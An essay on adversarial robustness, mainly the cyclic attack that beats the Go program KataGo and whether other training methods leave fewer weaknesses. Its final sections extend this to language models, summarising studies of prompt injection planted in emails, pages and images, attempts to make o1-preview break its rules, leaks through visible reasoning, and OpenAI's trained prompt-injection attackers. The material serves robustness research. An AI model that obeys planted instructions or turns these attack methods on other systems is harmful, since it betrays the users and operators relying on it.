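Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). They argue that convolutional networks struggle with both rings and ladders because they are designed to capture local patterns. Their mixed network won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo networks on the 19x19 board, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional one. The measured probability that the cyclic attack would succeed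 fell from 70.44% to 23.91%.

That is a large drop, but the test used 24 existing games and no newly trained adversary. It shows that the mixed network handled rings from an old attack better, but not how it would do against an attack designed for it. KataGo's May 2023 network looked even safer against the original adversary, winning about 94% of its games without any search, but the attack worked again after the adversary was trained further.

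The mixed network's training also makes the result harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues note that an early version of the project used supervised learning on games by people and convolutional programs, rather than self-play. Its networks could have learned about rings from different examples than a self-play program would see. Measuring how much the architecture contributes would require training two adversaries with equal computing, one against the mixed network and the other against a purely convolutional network that had learned from the same games.

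### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo's recent move to transformers makes this question more pressing. Its developers uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on August 25, 2026, and began switching self-play to them. According to KataGo's training website on September 15, training was "fast and healthy", but the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems with the training.

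The website's announcements cover the networks' strength and speed but include no measurements on ring positions. Nobody seems to have published such measurements elsewhere or trained an adversary against these networks. They are much stronger than the transformer Tseng and colleagues built, so they would better test whether a very strong transformer still has the weakness.

A low error rate on known rings wouldn't settle whether the architecture is to blame, though. KataGo's developers have been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022, so the new networks might do well on those positions because of this data rather than the architecture.

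### A simple rule that self-play struggles to find

If the architecture isn't the main cause, the problem may be what a network learns from playing itself. In Nim, a much simpler game than Go, networks trained this way can fail to learn a short rule for winning. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To tell who is winning, write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

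| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle column is odd, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the pile of 3. This leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, and every column is then even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The programs could learn small versions of the game, but progress slowed dramatically as it got larger. Zhou and Riis connect this with the difficulty neural networks have in learning parity (whether a total is odd or even). Changing one pile can change who is winning, so a rule based on only some of the piles is useless. With piles of 4 and 5 and a third, hidden pile of up to seven counters, the player to move loses only if the hidden pile has exactly one. Any other two piles in that range also have exactly one losing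 size for the hidden pile, so seeing two piles doesn't help predict who is winning.

In Go, by contrast, part of the board is usually a good guide to who is ahead, and local rules about groups nearly always work. A Nim program struggles because it has no useful approximation to start from, while a Go program may settle on one so good that ordinary games rarely expose its errors. The difficulty with Nim therefore doesn't explain the ring mistake, but it does show that search and self-play can miss a short rule that a person can learn in a few minutes.

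### How much a shortage of rings explains

The best-supported explanation is that self-play produces too few rings. This would explain why both kinds of network make the same mistake. It also fits the results of a change to KataGo's training. Its developers began to start a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, and within two months the network's evaluations of many rings had changed dramatically.

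But a shortage of rings in training can't be the whole explanation, because networks that have trained on many rings still lose to new kinds. A person can usually work out the principle from a few examples, while these networks seem to need examples of each variation. Wu's double counting might explain why, if each new example teaches the network an exception without replacing the faulty method. Nobody has yet shown that KataGo counts this way.

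It is also unclear how much self-play itself contributes to the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little, so it never has to correct how it evaluates groups. Their transformer also learned from self-play, so the experiment can't separate the effect of self-play from a more general weakness in how neural networks learn. Separating them would require a strong Go program trained without self-play and a new adversary trained to beat it.

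## Do other ways of training leave fewer weaknesses?

KataGo misjudges rings partly because the copies of itself it trains against never play to build them. Other training methods give a program a wider range of opponents or change how it learns from them. Some are proven to produce an unexploitable program, but the proofs require steps that nobody can carry out exactly in a large game. New exploiters trained against programs made with these methods have usually still won.

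### Mistakes that a copy never punishes

The counter game, in which players remove one, two or three counters from a pile, shows how self-play can miss a mistake. The program that wins 99.86% of its games blunders only when 21 counters are left, and it takes one counter whenever it is losing. If it plays a copy of itself from 25 counters, it leaves 24, the copy takes one, and neither ever faces 21. The blunder doesn't affect the result, so self-play gives no signal to correct it.

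In this game a single unusual move would expose the blunder, and random noise in training would soon produce one. But surrounding a ring in Go can take more than 100 moves, and an attacker who gets only some of them right loses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and destroy each other's bases. A program that has learned to fight on the ground does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. It therefore never finds out whether aircraft would win.

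*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) calls this kind of dead end a local equilibrium. Neither side gains from a small change to its play, although a large change might win every game. Self-play can also go in circles. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program can move from C to B to A and back to C, beating its previous version each time without getting better.

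Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow this kind of training can be. They trained pairs of players against each other at laser tag in separate runs, then paired players from different runs. On one map, the combined score was 72% lower for the new pairs than for the original pairs, even though all the players had trained in the same way.

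### Adding a best response each round

An older method, the double oracle algorithm, keeps every strategy it has found. It repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a table of how each strategy found so far does against each of the others.
2. Work out the equilibrium of the table, which is usually a mix of strategies.
3. Find the best response to that mix among all the strategies in the game, including those not yet in the table.
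4. Add the best response to the table, or stop if it gains nothing.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock, the table grows like this (1 is a win for the row, −1 a loss):

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (at the start) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper (added in round 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors (added in round 2) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When the table contains only rock, the equilibrium is to always play rock, and the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response wins more than it loses on average against that mix, so the algorithm stops.

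If the best responses are exact, the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium of the whole game. It stops only when no strategy in the game beats the current mix, and a finite game has only so many strategies to add. In the worst case it has to add all of them, as it does here, but in many games it needs far fewer.

Lanctot and colleagues extended this to games with too many strategies to list, with a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy in the table is a neural network, and the first one plays at random. In each round, a new network learns by trial and error against opponents drawn from the current mix. The system then plays it against the earlier networks, adds the results to the table, and works out a new mix.

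Several methods differ from PSRO only in how they weight earlier opponents during training. Fictitious play weights them all equally. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest finished opponent, and is close to the nine-round defense that Tseng and colleagues tried on KataGo.

The guarantee weakens because a trained network is only an approximate best response. If training always came within some small amount ε of the best possible result, the final mix would be exploitable by at most ε, but reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this. Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors overlooks scissors. The loop then stops at "always play paper" because it has found no weakness, although scissors beats paper every time. The same could easily happen in Go, where the original cyclic adversary trained for several hundred GPU-days before it made much progress against KataGo with search.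 A PSRO loop with less compute per round would have stopped without finding a weakness.

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO on Leduc poker, which is small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first and then leveled off, and a method based on fictitious play ended up less exploitable. They think this is because PSRO picks a whole network at the start of each game, while the other method learned to randomize more accurately at individual decisions. But PSRO won more against weak, fixed opponents.

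It also takes a lot of computing, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill in the table as the main reason. A hundred networks make 4,950 pairs, so 400 games per pair would come to almost two million.

### A league with its own exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained in a league of nearly 900 players, most of them frozen copies of 12 networks that were still learning. Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each playable race. Another three were main exploiters, which trained to beat the current main agents. The other six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

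A copy of a main exploiter joined the league once the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit. The exploiter then restarted from a network trained on human games to look for a different weakness.

Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players, favoring those they had trouble with. If a main agent beats player *B* in a fraction *w_B* of games, it meets *B* with probability

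$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - w_C)^p}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and a larger *p* concentrates more on the hardest ones. With *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A uniform mix would give a rare but devastating exploit too little weight to matter.

In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared pure self-play with a mixture of self-play and past opponents. The Elo ratings were almost the same, at 1,519 for self-play and 1,540 for the mixture. But the self-play agent's win rate against the past version that beat it most often averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

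The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and then play it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable it is in repeated play.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in the published replays that strong players still beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, an early attack that places gun towers near the opponent's base. AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was preparing.

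Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They think this happened because the exploiters were failing to search such a large space of strategies, not because the main agent was becoming more robust. In their own program, ROA-Star, they gave many exploiters a specific build order to follow. Some followed build orders that the main agent won with, and others followed ones it had barely learned.

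They compared the two programs after ten days of training, using the same computing for both:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against all players from both leagues | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

These opponents all came from the two leagues, so the comparison doesn't show how ROA-Star would do against a new exploiter. Three professionals then played 20 games each against a version trained for 50 days, and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one and 10 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues regard this as evidence of robustness, because none of the three found a strategy that kept winning. But ROA-Star had been ahead early in every series, so it must have lost more than half of the later games in the two series that ended 10–10.

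### Regret minimization and Stratego

Poker programs often use regret minimization, which doesn't train networks to exploit each other. After each round of learning, the program asks how much better it would have done by always choosing a particular action *a*:

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v(a, \tau_t) - v(\sigma_t, \tau_t) \right]$$

Here *σ_t* and *τ_t* are the two players' strategies in round *t*, and *v* is the program's average result. In the simplest version, the program chooses each action in the next round with probability proportional to that action's regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If it plays rock and loses to paper, the regret is 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won. In the next round it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

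When both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. The exploitability of these averages shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds. Counterfactual regret minimization applies the same idea at every decision point in a game like poker. In its basic form, it goes through the entire game tree each round, so the program also learns about situations that neither player would choose to enter.

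Bowling and colleagues used regret minimization to essentially solve limit hold'em, and they checked the result against an exact best response. Larger poker games need shortcuts, such as treating similar hands as identical, and then the guarantee covers only the simplified game. Researchers have tested DeepStack, which combines regret minimization with neural networks, against local best response but not against an exact best response.

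In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The possible arrangements are far too numerous for the search methods that work in poker. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead built DeepNash, which learns from self-play with a change that stops it from going in circles:

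1. It changes the reward so that a player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy.
2. Both players learn under the new reward until their strategies settle.
3. The settled strategies become the new references, and the process repeats.

If a player chooses action *a* with strategy *π* and the opponent chooses *b* with strategy *τ*, the changed reward is

$$r' = r - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

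where *η* sets the size of the penalty. In small games, Perolat and colleagues can prove that step 2 always settles and that repeating the process leads to an equilibrium of the original game. Their example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half the time. Starting from references of 99.9% heads and with *η* at 0.2, the players first settle at 89.6% and 26.3%. Two more rounds bring them to about 48% and 50%.

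DeepNash replaces the exact strategies with a neural network and ends each stage after a fixed number of steps, so the proof applies to it only approximately. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and beat older programs more than 97% of the time. Perolat and colleagues call it robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but none of the people or programs it played had trained to exploit it.

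Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program, faced a harder test. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced the program, which also uses regularized self-play but adds search during the game. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human Stratego player. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

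That rules out weaknesses that an expert could find and use within 20 games, but the cyclic adversary needed about a million training games to learn to beat KataGo.

We can't learn much from results against people about which training method is more robust, either. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train a program for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

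### Does a variety of opponents help?

Czempin and Gleave trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze the agent and trained a new adversary against it. In laser tag, an adversary needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to start beating an agent that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. It needed almost twice as many against an agent that had trained with 80 opponents.

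But each of the 80 opponents also trained for 25 million steps, so the defense took 81 times as much training as self-play. A successful attack also took more training than before, but only about 1.5% as much as the defense, down from about 60%. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average.

In their other game, a defender tries to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an aggressor which one it is. The standard attack failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending messages that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but an aggressor trained by self-play could lose to an opponent that sent them. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and 16 worked no better. The number of opponents a program needs to train against may therefore depend on how many distinct strategies the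 game has. Go seems to have many, judging by the variety of rings alone.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares several methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II, using experiments first published with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin in *FightLadder* (2024). The researchers took the highest-rated player from each method, froze it and trained an exploiter against it. The two figures in each cell are for players who start on the left and right of the screen:

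| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training used about 14 times as many steps as the independent learners and produced much stronger players, but they were hardly any harder to exploit. Most of the differences in the last column are within the margin of error. People could also beat the trained players fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

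None of these players was superhuman. The game's built-in opponent had a higher rating than most of them, so they probably had many ordinary weaknesses that better training would remove. The experiment still shows that a large gain in rating can leave exploitability almost unchanged.

The reverse can happen too. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied a competition card game called Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built a player that samples possible hands and decks for its opponent, then chooses the turn that does best on average. Rubin describes the two players as closely matched, but an exploiter trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of games, while one trained against the searching player won 61.9%.

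The comparison isn't quite even, because Rubin's player had different settings in the two matches. When it scored 50.5% against ByteRL, it sampled 64 possibilities and didn't know the opponent's deck. Against the exploiter, it sampled 16 and did know the deck. Sampling 64 against the exploiter made it easier to exploit, with the exploiter winning 69.3%. The advantage over ByteRL came from search rather than varied training, since Rubin's networks had only learned to imitate existing programs.

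### Keeping an archive of weaknesses

Exploiters often find one strategy that works and keep refining it. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) describes MADRID, a method that forces a broader search for weaknesses. He used it on TiZero, a program that plays a football video game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores game situations by the position of the ball, with a separate grid for each of several reference players. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the reference player would have done. The new situation replaces the one stored in its cell only if its regret is higher, so a serious weakness near one goal can't replace a milder one at midfield.

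This resembles the test of human robustness, with another program in place of the human. It also finds only weaknesses that a reference player avoids, so it would miss any mistake the references share. In Go, the cells could represent features of a ring, such as its size, its eyes and whether the inner group is alive. But programs trained by self-play would be poor references, since most of them misjudge rings too. MADRID also sets up each situation directly, so someone would still have to show that an opponent could reach it through legal play.

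### Defenders that change between games

All these tests freeze the victim, which makes the attacker's task much easier. Lanctot and colleagues point out that many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to succeed if the victim changes as well.

The important question is then how many games an attacker can win before the defender catches up. In the nine-round experiment on KataGo, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the network to beat them. If both sides had the same hardware and took turns training, the attacker would have a working attack for about one day in every 19.

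A real defender would probably do worse. Tseng and colleagues could train against the adversary itself, while someone running a Go server would have only the records of lost games. An attacker could also prepare several attacks and use them one at a time. Updating the program is also risky, because it may forget how to beat an older attack, and an opponent could deliberately play in ways that teach it bad habits.

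The defender could try to detect an attack while it is happening instead of retraining. ROA-Star does something similar by estimating the opponent's strategy from the units and buildings it has seen. Adding this and a reward for scouting to the rebuilt AlphaStar raised its win rate from 22% to 52% against one specialized opponent, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others. But the strategy estimator was trained on human games and stayed fixed afterward, so it might not recognize an attack that no human had used.

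A detector for Go would have to distinguish an adversary from an ordinary weak player, since both play bad opening moves. The detector would also be part of the system under attack, so an attacker with gray-box access could train against it and the Go program together.

### What nobody has tried on full-size Go

Nobody seems to have trained a superhuman program for full-size Go with PSRO, league training, regret minimization or DeepNash's method, then tested it with a new adversary. Nobody seems to have run this test on a defender that updates between games, either. The nine-round defense is the closest experiment, and it used a single line of adversaries instead of a varied population.

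Basic regret minimization is impossible for Go because it requires going through the whole game tree. DeepNash's method avoids that, but it mainly keeps learning from cycling between strategies and helps players randomize, whereas KataGo's problem is that it misjudges positions that rarely come up in its training. DeepNash also learns from self-play, so its training could easily miss the same positions.

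League training looks more promising, especially with exploiters that have specific goals. One exploiter could be rewarded for surrounding a ring with a living group inside, and another for surrounding a ring that contains a ko. A large lab could probably supply the computing power. AlphaStar's 12 networks used about 17,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI processor), compared with an estimated 21,681 GPU-days on V100s for KataGo's 2022 network. Those TPUs were several times as fast as a V100, so the league used more computing power than KataGo, but not vastly more.

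## Is Go an easy case, and what follows for other AI systems?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be a favorable place to build a robust AI system. Their argument has four premises:

1. Go programs are far better than people on average.
2. The opponent can only make legal moves, so there are few ways to attack.
3. Go is a zero-sum game, so making a program robust need not make it worse at ordinary play.
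4. The defenders had a clear first target, the cyclic attack, which people understand well enough to teach a novice how to stop it.

They conclude that if Go AIs can't be made robust, robustness will likely be even harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world applications. This follows only if Go is easier in the ways that matter, and in some ways it isn't.

### Skill and legal moves

When Tseng and colleagues wrote, image classifiers and language models struggled to beat people on average, so Go stood out. That contrast has faded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements, but also shows that leading models still make mistakes like miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture.

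Greater skill may not make an AI system much more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models of many sizes by adding a short string of text to messages the models had to classify. When the models judged movie reviews, the attack fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. In both Go and language models, researchers have found that more capable systems are not reliably more robust.

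The second premise is true of a single turn, when a Go player has at most 362 options, including passing. But an adversary with 200 legal moves on each of 100 turns can choose among about 10^230 sequences. The attack by Howe and colleagues added ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 10^47 combinations of ten. An attacker who can write a whole page has far more options than in either of these cases.

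The length of a game also helps the attacker. An image classifier makes one decision per picture, while a Go program makes more than a hundred per game, and one blunder can lose it. If each of 150 moves had an independent 0.1% chance of being a fatal blunder, the program would get through only 86% of games without one. An adversary does much better than chance by steering the game toward a blunder. AI agents that carry out long tasks have the same problem.

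The rules of Go do prevent attacks through channels the developers didn't expect. An AI agent, however, may encounter hostile content in an email, a web page, a file or an image, and its developers have to anticipate all of these.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

For the third premise, Tseng and colleagues contrast Go with a result about classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two classes. One strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and each of many weak features is only very slightly correlated with it.

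Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. One of them alone is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class moves the average to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because the shift is too small to flip that feature.

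Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable in their task. If a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction *δ* of ordinary inputs, and the strong feature is right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \leq \frac{p}{1-p} \, \delta$$

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data it learns from.

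Go has no such conflict in principle, because perfect play is also unbeatable. It is less clear that image classification does have one. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. When the strong feature already points to the wrong class, shifting the weak features makes all the evidence point to that class, so it is hard to call the classifier's answer a mistake. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because images from different classes are rarely close together in the standard datasets.

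Training for robustness can weaken a system's ordinary performance in practice, even where theory doesn't require a tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Go, the network that went through nine rounds of adversarial training lost 66% of its games against the original. A program that is both strong and robust must exist for Go, which may not be true of every task, but its existence doesn't make it easy to train.

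### Explaining the trap

A novice can learn to stop the cyclic attack from a short explanation, but KataGo learns only from games. A language model can be told in writing what to ignore, so Go may be the harder case in this respect.

The instruction helps only if the model can still follow it while under attack. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this on three models that answer questions about images. The attacker altered an image to make the model produce a particular sentence. In half the tests, the model also had an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table shows how strongly the model resisted producing the sentence at the end of the attack, with higher numbers being safer:

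| Earlier adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the pattern is clear for the model with the most training. An explanation seems to make a model more robust mainly when the model already has some robustness.

### What the Go experiments allowed the attacker

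The Go researchers attacked a fixed version of the AI, which they could query without limit. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious behavior and update the system after an attack. These measures would make an attack like the cyclic attack much harder to develop.

Limits on queries don't help if an attack developed on one system also works on another. In an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. McDonald and colleagues report that these images also fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time. The effect was weaker in Go, where the cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo without further training.

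Another advantage for the defender in Go is that everyone can agree on who won. A defender can't train a system to avoid failures that nobody can reliably identify. Zaremba and colleagues found that human graders often disagreed about whether a model's answer to a borderline request broke its rules. Image classification can be unclear too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that about 10% of the images in a standard robustness test no longer look like the objects they are labelled as once the attack has altered them.

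Go is easier to defend than most real applications because it has a clear score and a single channel of attack. It is harder in that games are long, nobody can explain a trap to the program, and the experiments gave the attacker unusually good access. The Go results show that great skill plus training on known attacks is not always enough, but because of these differences, we can infer much less from them about how hard any other system will be to defend.

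### Easy questions that models get wrong

Human robustness applies most directly to other AI systems, since it is defined by whether a system fails where an ordinary person would consistently have done better. *Humanity's First Exam* comes close to measuring this for language models. It has 136 groups of four similar questions, all meant to be easy for people, on tasks like counting objects or following an arrow in a picture.

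The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It does better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. This concentration is bad for robustness, because an attacker who finds one of those questions can keep using it.

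People answered correctly 90.8% of the time, but each person answered only one question from a group, and only once. Nobody measured whether a person would get 16 in a row right, so the 86% doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people. On a single try, the best models did better than the average person.

The exam also has no adversary. It includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so it is harder than a random set of easy questions but much milder than an attack trained against the model being tested. It still shows that some models fail on questions people find easy. All four people who tried the original questions solved 86 of them, and on 60 of those 86, at least one of the 18 models gave a wrong answer at least once.

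The results on one group of spatial questions look a lot like KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions in the group got only 11 wrong answers in total. This is only an analogy, because the Go researchers trained the network on some rings and then tested it on others, whereas nobody trained these models on the other three questions first.

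### Longer reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can give them more computation per answer, much as they can give KataGo more visits per move. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks in their tests.

When the right behavior was clear, such as solving a math problem while ignoring text planted by an attacker, the attack success rate often fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. KataGo did worse against the cyclic attack, which still won 72% of games at ten million visits. When it was unclear whether the rules allowed a request, longer reasoning made little difference, because the attacker could usually find a version that the model was allowed to answer.

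Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so the improvement was uneven.

Later studies found limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025; this is Tong Wu, not KataGo's developer) repeated the test on 12 openly available models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* One model ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, and about 75% of the time with a limit of 16,000. Like the OpenAI team, they found that more reasoning helped little against requests that were harmful in themselves.

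They also found that longer reasoning can make things worse if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of a leak somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If *p* is one in ten thousand, that probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their tests, the share of cases where one model's reasoning stayed free of such material fell from about 90% to below 20%. Whether this does real harm depends on what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less. Neither problem has an equivalent in the Go experiments, where the adversary couldn't change the victim's number of visits and more search didn't expose anything.

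Longer reasoning helps least with images. The altered images that fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar pattern without an attacker, when more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of fully correct groups from 55% to 98% on math and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

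McDonald and colleagues think that reasoning helps when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. To test this, they took a model that gained little from longer reasoning on attacked images and made its image-processing component more robust. Longer reasoning then helped significantly. The same pattern appears in Go, where extra search reduced losses more for the networks that had trained on rings than for the undefended one. The two sets of experiments use different measures, but both suggest that extra reasoning or search can't make up for a network that processes the image or evaluates the position badly.

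### The cost of attack and defense

Training-compute robustness is harder to carry over to other AI systems. The Go studies measure the compute needed to train an adversary that wins repeatedly. Most work on language models measures the compute needed to find an attack on one input, and that attack may not work on the next input.

Howe and colleagues compared this cost with the computing spent on adversarial training, using models that classify messages as spam. For a fixed attack success rate of 2%, the attacker's computing *A* grew with the defender's computing *D* roughly as

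$$A \propto D^s \quad \text{with } s < 1$$

If *s* were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as the models got bigger. If the trend continued, defense would eventually take less compute than attack.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also has encouraging results for large models. It measures how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before attacks succeed at most 10% of the time, and finds that larger models need less in proportion to the compute used for their original training. But when the models were trained only against a weak attack, none reached that target against a stronger one.

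A model that takes more computing to attack isn't always more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that larger language models take more computing to attack without becoming equally harder to break. Part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more computing. Deep search has the same effect on KataGo, which inflates the computing needed to attack it.

Defenses against one version of an attack can also miss another, as they did in Go. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added text to the end of a message. The larger models could also handle most attacks that put the text a little earlier, but no model could reliably handle text at the beginning. This is one of the closest measured parallels to the ring attacks, since a small change that would hardly matter to a person was enough to get past the defense. (Howe's team included Tseng and Gleave,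 who also worked on the Go studies.)

Making image classifiers as robust as people through more computing alone looks impractical. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train a classifier for small images that was 74% accurate on images altered to fool it. People score around 90% on the same altered images, and the team estimated that matching them with existing methods would take about 10^30 operations. That would take 25,000 of the best processors of the time around 3,000 years.

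### Training attackers and defenders together

The closest language-model equivalent of the nine-round Go experiment is much larger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack other language models while those models learned to resist it. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

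In smaller experiments, the team also trained attackers without letting the defender learn, as was done with the Go adversaries. These attackers did well mainly against the model they had practiced on and were more likely to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Letting a single defender learn too often led to the same narrowing. Training against many defenders at once produced more varied attacks, even in a test where all nine defenders stayed fixed.

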